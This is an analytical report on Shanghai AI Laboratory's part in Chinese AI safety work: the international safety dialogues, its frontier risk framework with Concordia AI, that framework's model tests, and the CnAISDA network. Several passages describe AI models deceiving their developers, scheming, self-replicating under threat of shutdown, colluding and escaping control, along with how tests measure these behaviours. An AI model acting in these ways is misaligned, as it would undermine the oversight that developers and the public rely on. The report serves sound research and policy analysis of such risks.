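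The second problem became a red line in Beijing. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* reports that the signatories wanted to keep AI systems from deceiving their creators about how likely the systems were to cross one of the other lines. This rule protects the others because a developer cannot enforce a ban on self-copying, for instance, if the system can conceal that it is able to copy itself. But the Beijing signatories were still setting a limit for future systems.

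The emphasis moved towards institutions in Venice. The signatories warned that losing control of AI systems, or malicious use of them, could be catastrophic, a sentence that Futurism used as its headline. They added that the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), published by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research. They also asked for research on verification, so that people could trust the safety claims of companies and governments, which might otherwise mislead them.

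The Shanghai signatories stated that some current systems already have both the capability and the propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. Concordia AI noted that the earlier statements had placed such risks largely in the future, and interpreted the change as a sign of greater urgency.

The change is real but narrow. The sentence on current systems is about undermining safety efforts. The signatories also wrote of increasing evidence that advanced future systems "may" deceive humans and escape control, but they did not claim that any system had escaped.

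The signatories' claim about propensity is also more contestable than their claim about capability. One clear example is enough to show that a system can do something, but showing that it tends to do it requires evidence of how often and in what circumstances it does so. IDAIS reports that the statement includes several examples and case studies. If these come from experiments that researchers set up to provoke bad behaviour, they are good evidence of capability and weaker evidence of what the same systems do in ordinary use. Even so, 15 people based in China and 17 based elsewhere endorsed both claims, and among them were two researchers from a state-backed laboratory and two from CAICT.

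### Hinton's meetings with Chinese officials

According to TMTPost, Shanghai Party secretary Chen Jining received Hinton and other foreign guests on the morning of 24 July. The dialogue still had a day to run. Two of the guests, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, did not sign the Consensus, so the guest list did not simply match the dialogue's.

In Shanghai Municipal Government's brief English account, *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), Chen calls AI a strategic priority for the city and encourages the experts to pool their expertise through WAIC. He wants a governance framework that steers AI in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction". The guests praise Shanghai's progress in innovation and governance. The city then listed the meeting in its weekly diary of foreign contacts, *Recap* (2025), alongside the mayor's meetings with the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and the president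 of Madagascar's senate.

In these accounts, city officials named only Hinton and described the visitors as guests of WAIC, without mentioning the dialogue, its statement or the laboratory. Concordia AI's summary of the official readout adds that the guests stressed that the opportunities of AI come with challenges and that progress "must be balanced with safety". The English accounts omit this, so foreign readers learned that Hinton had praised the city but not that anyone had raised a difficulty. None of these versions records which risks the two sides discussed.

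During WAIC, Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and other officials from the ministry. Concordia AI reports that Long stressed that China considers both development and safety important. Hinton told him that AI posed several safety risks and had to remain under human control, and that this was a promising area for cooperation between countries. The readout is more informative than the one from the Chen meeting because it includes Hinton's warning as well as his polite remarks, but it does not specify the risks or record what Long thought of the warning. Based on Hinton's public speeches, Concordia AI considered it likely that he discussed loss of control with both Chen and Long. That inference is reasonable, but it does not show what either official thought of his views.

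No source shows that the laboratory arranged either meeting, though it had plausible connections to both. The Shanghai government founded it, and a vice minister from Long's ministry spoke at its plenary on 26 July, the day Hinton joined Zhou on stage. But others had connections at least as good. Yao attended the meeting with Chen, and the Party secretary's office and the WAIC organisers had their own reasons to want photographs with a Nobel laureate.

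At the Beijing dialogue, the scientists also met senior officials and chief executives, on the second day. BAAI was the local partner, and the laboratory had no role. Access to officials therefore seems to come with holding the dialogue in China with a well-connected partner, which does not have to be the laboratory.

IDAIS reports that the Shanghai participants presented the Consensus to senior Chinese officials and technology executives after their technical discussions. It does not name the officials, so it is unclear whether Chen was among them. After the Beijing dialogue, IDAIS reported that officials had been enthusiastic about the statement, but it reported no reaction after Shanghai. The reception may have been cooler, or the account may just be shorter.

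There is little evidence that the Consensus influenced policy. On 26 July, WAIC released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. Concordia AI's list of the plan's safety provisions includes risk testing, shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests and an international framework for sharing information about threats, but not red lines or deception. The listed provisions fit well with the first Shanghai demand and with the idea of an international body. However, officials must have drafted most of the plan before the scientists finished their statement, so the overlap probably reflects ideas already in circulation.

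The best testimony that the dialogues influenced policy predates the July 2025 meeting. After the Venice meeting, Zhang Ya-Qin said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference when making policy, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. As a founder of the series, he was well placed to know and had an interest in saying so.

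### Venice, London and what the partnership changed

FAR.AI and then the Forum have found new partners for every dialogue. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) names the first two partners.

| Dialogue | Partners | The laboratory's part |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation | None |
| Beijing, March 2024 | BAAI | None |
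| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Guest: talk by Zhou; Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao sign |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Qi Zhi Institute and the laboratory | Partner: Zhou attends; Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie sign |
| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Not an organiser |

The partners are usually based where the meeting is held, so the laboratory's position in July 2025 looks like a one-time role as local partner that ended when the series moved on. The same number of people from the laboratory signed when it was a guest as when it was a partner.

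Before the Shanghai partnership, the series had already met in China and worked with a Chinese state-backed partner, BAAI, which has the support of the Beijing city government. People based in China made up 13 of the 24 signatories in Beijing, 11 of 31 in Venice and 15 of 32 in Shanghai. Their share seems to depend more on the country where the scientists met than on which institute hosted them.

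The Chinese institutions taking part did change. BAAI's leaders signed in Beijing and Venice, but none of them signed in Shanghai. Two scholars from Fudan University, in Shanghai, and the two CAICT staff signed instead. CAICT had nobody on the earlier lists, and its arrival may matter most in practice, since its staff work on the safety commitments that Chinese companies sign. The partners may have suggested these people, or the Forum may have invited them on its own initiative.

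The timing also helped, because foreign scientists who came for the closed dialogue could stay for WAIC and repeat their concerns to a much larger audience, as Hinton did. The organisers had used a similar arrangement in 2023, when they met just before the British summit, so the idea may not have come from Shanghai. But the laboratory was the only one of the three organisations that also ran a plenary at WAIC, which was the most distinctive thing it could offer.

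The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The Safe AI Forum organised it with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), which prints the full statement and does not mention the laboratory. The dialogue focused on misuse by people. The signatories warned that terrorists, criminals and even individuals with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow more slowly. They mentioned loss of control, the main topic of the Shanghai meeting, only at the end, among wider future risks.

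The London signatories were more specific than those in Shanghai about what governments should do. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing and delay release, and to write these into a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary promises. They said the United States and China had particular responsibility for coordination. For open models, they recommended filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, because a developer cannot recall such a model after release. They admitted that filtering would only slow the spread of this knowledge while researchers worked on stronger safeguards.

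Three months later, Sören Mindermann discussed the proposal to filter training data at the Science Frontier Forum. The laboratory had no organising role in London, but it gave ideas from the dialogues a platform at the forum, where it had a say in the programme.

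## The frontier risk framework written with Concordia AI

Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, and Zhou Bowen announced version 1.0 at the WAIC plenary on 26 July 2025. Four days earlier, on the first day of the Shanghai dialogue, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) had posted *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report on how 18 AI models performed in tests for severe risks. The tests rely on the framework. The laboratory asks others to cite the report as Shanghai AI Lab (2025).

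The scientists at the dialogue wanted red lines that outsiders could verify. The framework addresses the prior, more practical questions of how a developer should draw such a line and what it should do when a model comes near it.

The framework, labelled F1, is part of SafeWork, the safety programme that Zhou presented at the plenary. It is the only part that the laboratory wrote as guidance for other organisations. The other parts are research projects, including a reasoning model called R1. According to Concordia AI, the model's developers claim that safety-oriented reinforcement learning gave it "intrinsic safety reasoning and self-reflection abilities".

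### Foreign models for the framework

Frontier risk frameworks began with American companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) dates them to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a primer on the idea. In such a framework, a company decides in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection, and what that protection would be. Deciding early matters because a company with a finished model and waiting customers has strong reasons to judge the danger acceptable.

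The laboratory acknowledged drawing on these documents. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), its paper on Zhou's idea that safety should keep pace with capability, introduced the yellow line to "complement and extend" policies such as Anthropic's. Models above the line would need more rigorous assurance than the basic testing required below it. The paper also argued that scientists must agree on the nature of the risks before anyone can place the lines. Such agreement is hard to reach, and seven months later the laboratory published a framework without waiting for it.

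Concordia AI calls the result China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. The claim comes from a co-author, but it is plausible if "comprehensive" means covering the whole process from listing risks to assigning responsibility. The laboratory's framework has no regulatory backing, unlike China's similarly named *AI Safety Governance Framework*. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released that document, and the regulator guided the project.

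### Six parts and two lines

The six parts of the framework follow the order in which a developer would do the work. In identification, the developer lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, and in thresholds it decides how much danger is too much. Analysis means testing the model, and evaluation means comparing the results with the thresholds. Mitigation reduces the risk. Governance covers the committees and duties that make sure the other five parts are done properly. The developer sets the thresholds before testing because, once it had seen the results, it would be tempted to set them just above those results.

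The framework sets lines in seven areas. Three concern harm that people could do with a model's help: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and persuasion and manipulation. Three more concern a model escaping its developers' control through strategic deception, uncontrolled autonomous AI research, or self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines without human supervision. The seventh is collusion, where several AI agents work together, for example to defraud people. The laboratory treats collusion as a systemic risk because the danger comes from the group and not from any one model.

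In the framework, a red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line marks a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome and serves as an early warning. This is a third meaning of "red line" in the dialogues and documents around the laboratory. The scientists in Beijing mostly wanted to ban capabilities, and those in Shanghai wanted to ban actions, while the framework starts from the harm and works back to its possible causes.

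The framework uses E-T-C analysis, which breaks a scenario down into deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a later companion document, defines the three terms. The environment is the setting in which people use the model, including who the users are, what rules apply and who oversees its use. The threat source is what sets off the harm, such as a criminal, an operator's mistake or the model's own misaligned aims. The enabling capability is what the model can do that makes the harm possible. Analysts pay most attention to "bottleneck" abilities, without which the whole plan would fail.

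Harm occurs only when all three come together, so a developer can lower the risk by changing any one of them. For instance, checking customers' identities keeps out some threat sources without changing the model.

A model falls into one of three zones depending on how it compares with the thresholds. Developers can deploy a green-zone model routinely while they keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has dealt with the risk.

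Shanghai AI Lab uses the term "red line" somewhat inconsistently. If a red line is an outcome, a model can't cross one in a laboratory test, since nobody has been harmed. A test can show only that the model has abilities that would make the outcome likely. But the lab also calls red lines "intolerable thresholds", which sounds more like a property of the model, and reports whether models crossed them. "No model crossed a red line" therefore means that, in the testers' judgement, none showed enough ability to make the worst outcomes likely.

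### Biological misuse from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to take one danger of its new chat model through all six parts. Identification is fairly easy. The danger is that someone uses the model to overcome the difficulties of making a biological weapon. This counts as misuse because it requires a person with bad intentions.

To set thresholds, the company starts with an outcome it cannot accept, such as an attack with many victims in which the model gave decisive help. It then works back through E-T-C. The threat source might be someone with modest scientific training, and the environment might be a public chat service that does not check users' identities. The capability might be finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which fail for reasons that beginners cannot see. A model that does this could stand in for an experienced colleague, whereas one that repeats biological information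 adds little, because a great deal of it is already public. Shanghai AI Lab picked out this troubleshooting ability because it could significantly lower the technical barriers for an attacker.

The analysis in the July 2025 report used three biology and chemistry tests. One measured whether a model could find and explain errors in biological laboratory protocols. The other two, one on biology and one on chemistry, measured hazardous knowledge and reasoning, and how readily a model refused inappropriate requests.

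Two models with similar overall results could carry very different risks if those results combine knowledge and refusal. A model that knows a great deal but always refuses may be safe enough on the company's own servers. But if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), users can train away the refusals and keep the knowledge.

In the evaluation step, the company assigns a zone, which is difficult because it has to link test scores to real-world scenarios. Shanghai AI Lab wrote that it was "unable to rule out the possibility" that most of its 18 models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risk, and that any stronger claim would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. A score on protocol errors does not measure how much further a real beginner would get with the model's help, and a trial with real people in a real laboratory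 is slow and expensive. It is sensible to treat a model as yellow when that zone cannot be ruled out, because waiting for proof would leave very little time to respond.

For mitigation in the yellow zone, Tse and colleagues list identity checks on users, restrictions on what users can ask and what the model can answer, and oversight of where and how customers deploy the model in version 2.0 of the framework. The company would test again with these safeguards in place, repeating the process until the remaining risk was acceptable. Governance in the same version means risk committees, review boards and clear lines of accountability inside the company. Someone other than the product team should be able to hold back the release.

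### What Concordia AI brought

How the two organizations divided the work is only partly clear. Concordia AI describes the laboratory as having released the framework "in partnership with" it, and says its technical staff contributed to the July 2025 tests. The laboratory lists everyone who wrote the report on those tests under its own name. They include a Weibing Wang, and the same name appears among Concordia AI's contributors to the 2026 companion, so some of the people listed under the laboratory probably worked for Concordia AI.

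Most likely, the laboratory ran the bulk of the experiments, which need engineers and a lot of computing, while Concordia AI put more of its effort into the framework's text and finding readers for it abroad. The English edition of version 2.0 is on Concordia AI's website, while the second round of tests has 21 authors, all listed under the laboratory.

Shanghai AI Laboratory probably needed Concordia AI least for help with English, since its own scientists regularly publish in the language. Concordia AI's close knowledge of the American frameworks mattered more. The joint framework uses the same stages and much the same vocabulary as those documents, so foreign readers can easily compare them. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, also co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) with researchers from Oxford, MIT, Stanford and SaferAI, a European group that grades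 companies' frameworks.

Concordia AI's status also helped bring in readers. It describes itself as an independent social enterprise, and a foreign researcher who hesitates to work with a state laboratory may be willing to comment on a draft from Concordia AI. The laboratory already had ties to its partner, as Zhou had closed Concordia AI's forum at WAIC a year earlier.

### How it compares with Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks

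The versions in force when the laboratory published were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, of May 2025, and the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, of April 2025. (Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.)

Both companies defined their thresholds by capability. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for example, applies when a model gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known threat, compared with what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this comparison among the tests for a risk worth tracking: the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it without frontier AI. None of E-T-C's three dimensions includes such a baseline, so an analyst could conclude that a scenario is dangerous without asking whether people could already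 cause the same harm with a library and a search engine.

E-T-C gives more weight to the setting. The same model could be green in a supervised hospital system and yellow in an anonymous chat service. In practice, though, the laboratory assigns zones to models regardless of setting, and explains that it could not place collusion in a zone because this risk "cannot be assessed when discussing the relationship between model capability and risk only". Its zones rest mainly on capability, the C in E-T-C, so its tests are more like OpenAI's than the method suggests.

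The frameworks differ much more in who decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had adequate safeguards and informed the board. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The laboratory and Concordia AI wrote for developers in general, so they could recommend committees and review boards but could not say who would sit on them. An outsider can complain that Anthropic's chief executive broke the company's policy, but the laboratory's framework makes no equivalent person responsible.

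The laboratory's framework has the strictest wording on what happens when a model crosses a line. It requires a developer to suspend "development and/or deployment" of a model in the red zone. Anthropic required stronger safeguards, and would hold back or withdraw a model only if it could not provide them. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at its High level, and also during development at its Critical level. However, the "and/or" in the laboratory's wording lets a developer keep training a model as long as it promises not to release it. A model can still be dangerous during training if it might copy itself or deceive its developers, and three of the framework's seven areas concern such risks.

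Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy handled uncertain results better than the laboratory's framework. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. Under that rule, the laboratory's biological results would have put most of the 18 models in the yellow zone.

### Whom it binds

The framework is not binding. Concordia AI describes it as "a guideline for general-purpose AI model developers", so its suspension rule for the red zone is only advice unless a developer commits to following it. Anthropic's milder rule was at least a public promise about its own models, and customers, journalists and employees could hold the company to it.

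Chinese companies were slow to make promises of this type. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers that had published a frontier safety policy, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese one. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* compared eight companies and identified a framework for each of the five American ones but for none of the three Chinese ones, DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba Cloud. Many Chinese companies have signed a separate, vaguer set of safety commitments, which Concordia AI says do not define the frontier risks they refer to.

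Z.AI has come closest to adopting the laboratory's framework. In November 2026, it and Concordia AI published the companion by Tse and colleagues, which covers open-weight models, those that anyone can download. Three of the eight contributors work at Z.AI, and the document adopts the red and yellow lines from version 2.0 of the laboratory's framework. But it makes recommendations to developers, and Z.AI does not promise in it to classify its own models.

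Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is some evidence that the company acts in a similar spirit. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. They present this as an example of choosing a suitable release channel, but they do not say that Z.AI had put GLM-5.3 in the yellow zone or consulted the framework. The release is therefore better evidence that the company was cautious than that it had adopted the framework.

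### Version 2.0 and open models

The laboratory and Concordia AI issued version 2.0 of the framework in July 2026, a year after the first. According to Tse and colleagues, it keeps the six stages and three zones, and its red lines now cover cyber offence, biological threats, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Deception, self-replication and uncontrolled research would all fit under loss of control. The red lines are close to the four risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which are cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), harmful manipulation and loss of control. The overlap makes the two frameworks easier to compare, though it does not show that either copied the other.

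The companion, which one of the framework's authors helped write, also contains the most serious criticism of the framework. The criticism is that all the yellow-zone tools that version 2.0 lists depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can use the model without identity checks, filters or oversight. Every Chinese model that the laboratory tested in July 2025 had open weights, so the yellow zone was least useful for the type of model that Chinese companies were releasing.

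Tse and colleagues propose several fixes. They would have developers judge an open model by the most dangerous version a well-resourced person could produce through further training, and so set a lower threshold than for a closed model. In the yellow zone, they replace the missing controls with staged release or access for vetted researchers. They favour filtering dangerous material out of the training data, as scientists at the London dialogue had recommended for biology, because users cannot reactivate knowledge the model never learned. They also add a fourth dimension, societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

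This last addition is reasonable, but it makes shared international lines harder to set. If the threshold depends on how resilient a society is, the same model can be acceptable in one country and unacceptable in another. People can copy open weights across borders in minutes, so a developer would have to set its line by the least resilient country the model might reach. The companion does not propose this.

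### The July 2025 tests

Shanghai AI Lab picked 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese, six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. Of the ten foreign models, Meta made four, OpenAI and Anthropic two each, and Google and the French company Mistral one each. The models with disclosed sizes ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. All five closed models were American, which makes it hard to tell differences between countries from differences between open and closed models.

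The researchers first measured the models' general ability, to see whether more capable models were also riskier. They used a dozen existing benchmarks in coding, reasoning, mathematics and other fields. They ran most of these on OpenCompass, an open-source evaluation platform, and used Inspect AI, a tool built by the British government's AI safety institute. They then ran separate experiments for the seven areas.

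No model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. For self-replication, and for deception and scheming, most models were in the green zone, but several reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) were in the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they could shift the opinions of people or other models. The results for biology and chemistry were uncertain, as described above, and collusion was not assigned a zone. No model reached a red line in any area that had one.

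The green result for uncontrolled AI research is weaker than it sounds. The laboratory tested whether a model appears to share its developers' aims during development while secretly pursuing different ones. It did not measure whether a model can carry out AI research without supervision, which one would expect a test in this area to do. The experiment is worth doing, but a model could pass easily and still be very capable of improving other models on its own. The result shows little about how fast an automated research effort could run, or who would notice if it went wrong.

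The most useful finding may be that newer models scored gradually worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. Under Zhou's law, safety should rise with capability, but the laboratory's own data showed the opposite in these areas.

### The February 2026 update

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published version 1.5 of the report, under the same title, on 15 February 2026. They tested 13 models, eight from six Chinese companies and five from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They said they updated the report because models had become more capable, more of them acted as autonomous agents, researchers had described new types of risk, and open models had gained a larger share of use. To support the case for an update, they cited an estimate by METR, an American organization, that the length of task an AI agent can complete was doubling about every seven months.

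| Risk area | July 2025 (18 models) | February 2026 (13 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model past the yellow line | Good at easy and medium exercises, poor at long or complex ones |
| Biological and chemical | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models | Not updated |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Recent reasoning models much more persuasive |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, several reasoning models yellow | A little bad training data can make a model dishonest in unrelated subjects |
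| Uncontrolled AI research | No model past the yellow line | Agents pick up unsafe habits and tools as they work |
| Self-replication | Most green, several reasoning models yellow | New scenario with limited resources and the threat of shutdown |
| Collusion | Tested, but no zone | Not updated |

In cyber offence, Liu and colleagues added 17 complex cases to their own benchmark, bringing it to 32 environments. More capable models did better at hacking exercises, but they seldom recovered when their first attempt failed. This limit applied to the models of January 2026 and may not have lasted long. In August 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that the risk indices on Concordia's own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

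The researchers studied whether flawed examples in the data used for further training make a model deceptive. Contamination of 1% to 5% was enough to make a model dishonest across subjects, and reducing the share of bad examples improved honesty only marginally. This is worrying for any developer that trains models on large collections of text nobody has read in full.

The section on AI research moved to what the researchers call "misevolution". An agent that stores memories and builds its own tools can gradually learn unsafe shortcuts or reuse a flawed tool. Reminding the agent to be safe gave only superficial protection. The researchers also watched agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found that interaction there "may not" make the agents less safe, wording that suggests they were cautious about the finding.

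Version 1.5 also proposes remedies, whereas the 2025 report mostly measured dangers. One remedy sets an attacking AI against a defending AI so that the defender learns to repair more security flaws. Another cut the measured shift in opinion during persuasion by up to 62% without harming general ability. But both the persuader and its target were AI models, and the training seems to make the target harder to persuade, so the result is not evidence that people would be any safer from a persuasive model.

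Liu and colleagues kept biological and chemical risk and collusion in their list of seven areas but did not update them. Their four reasons for a new version explain what they added, but not why they left these two areas unchanged. Collusion did not fit the zones in 2025, so there may have been little to update. The lack of an update on biological and chemical risk is harder to explain. The researchers may have lacked the specialised threat modelling that they had called for in July 2025, or they may have thought the results too sensitive to publish. Either would be understandable, but the area with the least conclusive result in 2025 went without new tests in 2026, when the models were much stronger.

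The summary table in version 1.5 also drops the 2025 version's column of zones, so readers have to check the individual experiments to see whether any of the 13 models had moved from green to yellow. The text lists models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral as part of the selection, but none of them are in the list of models tested. That sentence seems to be left over from 2025. The slip is small, but a foreign reader checking how careful the laboratory is with detail would notice it.

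### A laboratory that builds models and judges them

The laboratory has a conflict of interest in rating other developers' models because it develops large models of its own. It competes with the companies whose models it puts in the yellow zone, and it could rate its own models too leniently. Its state sponsor would also like Chinese models to compare well with American ones.

None of the laboratory's own models appears in either report, so it did not assess its own work. Timing may explain the omission in July 2025, at least for SafeWork-R1, the model trained for safety, which the laboratory announced sixteen days after the evaluation period closed. Timing is a much weaker explanation for version 1.5, whose evaluation period ran to 31 January 2026. A framework written for developers would be more convincing if the laboratory, itself a developer, had published assessments of its own models.

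The headline results show little sign of national favouritism. The laboratory reported patterns by type of model, most notably a difference between reasoning models and the rest, and did not claim that Chinese models were safer. This is some evidence of fairness, but favouritism could also have affected the choice of tests or where the risk thresholds were set, and it would be harder to see there.

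Others can check much of the work because the researchers named the exact versions of the models and used public benchmarks alongside their own. Anyone with enough computing power can download 13 of the 18 models from 2025 and repeat the experiments, though the American companies may withdraw the five closed ones. The tests for cyber offence and biology are harder to repeat, since publishing every detail would help attackers.

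A second evaluator would help too. Concordia AI runs its own monitoring platform and builds no frontier models, but it co-wrote the framework and its staff worked on the first set of tests. Its agreement with the laboratory is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement from an institute that had no part in either.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their own frameworks and know their models far better than outsiders do, but they also decide for themselves whether those models have crossed a risk threshold. Shanghai AI Laboratory has less access to the closed models and less to lose from a bad result. A foreign government that wanted reliable results would probably want tests from both the developer and an outside laboratory.

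### Foreign readers

Zhou's page at Tsinghua University describes the July 2025 report (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" but doesn't name any. "Adopted" could mean that a government institute uses the tests, or only that one of its researchers cited the paper. Until someone names an institution, the claim is mainly evidence of how Zhou, the laboratory's director, wants people to see the work.

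The laboratory's absence from METR's list is weak evidence about the framework's quality, because METR collects the policies of companies that develop models, and the framework is a guideline for others.

The evidence of foreign interest is firmer for the companion on open models. Tse and colleagues thank participants in two workshops that Concordia AI co-hosted in 2026, one at a conference on safe and ethical AI in Paris and the other at WAIC, with the American organisation FAR.AI. They also thank Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who works on open-weight safety, for comments. Foreign experts thus helped shape a document that builds directly on the laboratory's framework, but Concordia AI invited them, and the laboratory is not among the named hosts.

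## Membership of the China AI Safety and Development Association

Shanghai AI Laboratory belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's official counterpart for foreign governments that want to discuss AI safety. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) quotes the association's website, which describes it as "representing China" in dialogue with similar institutions abroad. The laboratory takes part in the association under a national name alongside seven other institutions, whereas it speaks for itself at its WAIC plenary and in its risk framework.

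### Why China chose a network

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, each a government body that would test models made by its own country's companies. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a BAAI conference in June 2024 at which several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese equivalent. A month later the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of building a system to supervise AI safety. Some observers took this as a hint that a Chinese institute was coming, and ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* described a single official body as still plausible.

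Several groups wanted to serve as China's AI safety institute. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced one "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. That September he showed a United Nations audience a slide about another network, whose name was nearly the same as the one the association later took. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a city-level body.

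Singer and colleagues think the government preferred a network because it did not have to choose among the rival candidates. Each kept its own staff and money, and foreigners could deal with them under one name. They also think a body without powers over developers leaves the government free to decide later how strictly to regulate them, at a time when it wants AI to drive economic growth. The first reason is more convincing because the rivalry is well documented, whereas a small agency with no powers would have left the government equally free.

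Foreign examples probably mattered less. Canada, France and India also divided the work among existing organisations, but France and India announced their arrangements only in January 2025, months after Zeng showed his slide. Their choice did make it easier to present a network as normal.

A weakness of this arrangement was that CnAISDA could speak for Chinese safety research but relied on its members for any testing. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research team or budget at the association. Britain's institute, by contrast, began with a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

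### The launch in Paris

The association debuted publicly on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) organised the event, which I-AIIG described in *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). More than 60 experts took part, and Xue Lan chaired the meeting.

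One foreign speaker, Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, explained why a Chinese counterpart to the foreign institutes might be useful. He argued that countries can deal with deepfakes and misinformation mostly through their own laws, but that the few countries building frontier AI must coordinate to prevent a loss of control over it. He wanted a global network of safety institutes for that purpose. I-AIIG lists the laboratory among the participating institutions, but none of the speakers whose remarks it reports were from the laboratory.

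Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, an attendee's account, describes the Chinese government delegation as low-key, although a vice premier led it, and counts the new association among the main points of interest. As a body of scholars, the association could speak more openly than the officials.

At the launch, the association circulated an initiative with six proposals. Its members wanted the United Nations to be the central platform for governance and safety institutes around the world to share their findings on common risks. They also called for scientific agreement on red lines. The English text includes a call for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese text refers only to early warning about such systems. The laboratory's yellow line is such a threshold, so only the English version comes close to endorsing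 its method.

Open models are also a source of some tension. The initiative sought the means to curb the spread of dangerous models. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who became the association's main public champion, argued in a newspaper article that month that open-source systems may be easier to misuse but that their transparency makes problems easier to find. She was answering Yoshua Bengio, who has warned against releasing ever more powerful models openly. Her position is compatible with the initiative's only if someone can identify a dangerous model before its developer publishes it.

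The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order and calls the body a "network" (网络). Singer and colleagues suggest that the order may reflect an effort to stress safety abroad and development at home.

### The eight members

The association's website listed eight "institutes" when DigiChina examined it a few days before the launch.

| Member | Type of institution | Known part in the association |
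|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | Contact address; many of the leading figures |
| Peking University | University | No separate part known |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research institute | Home institution of Zeng Yi |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Research institute backed by Beijing | Evaluates models |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Policy institute under the industry ministry | Evaluates models; runs the voluntary commitments |
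| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Industrial research body under the same ministry | Probably support, or a voice for industry |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research institute | Evaluates models; Zhou Bowen among the listed leaders |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute | Co-organised the Paris launch |

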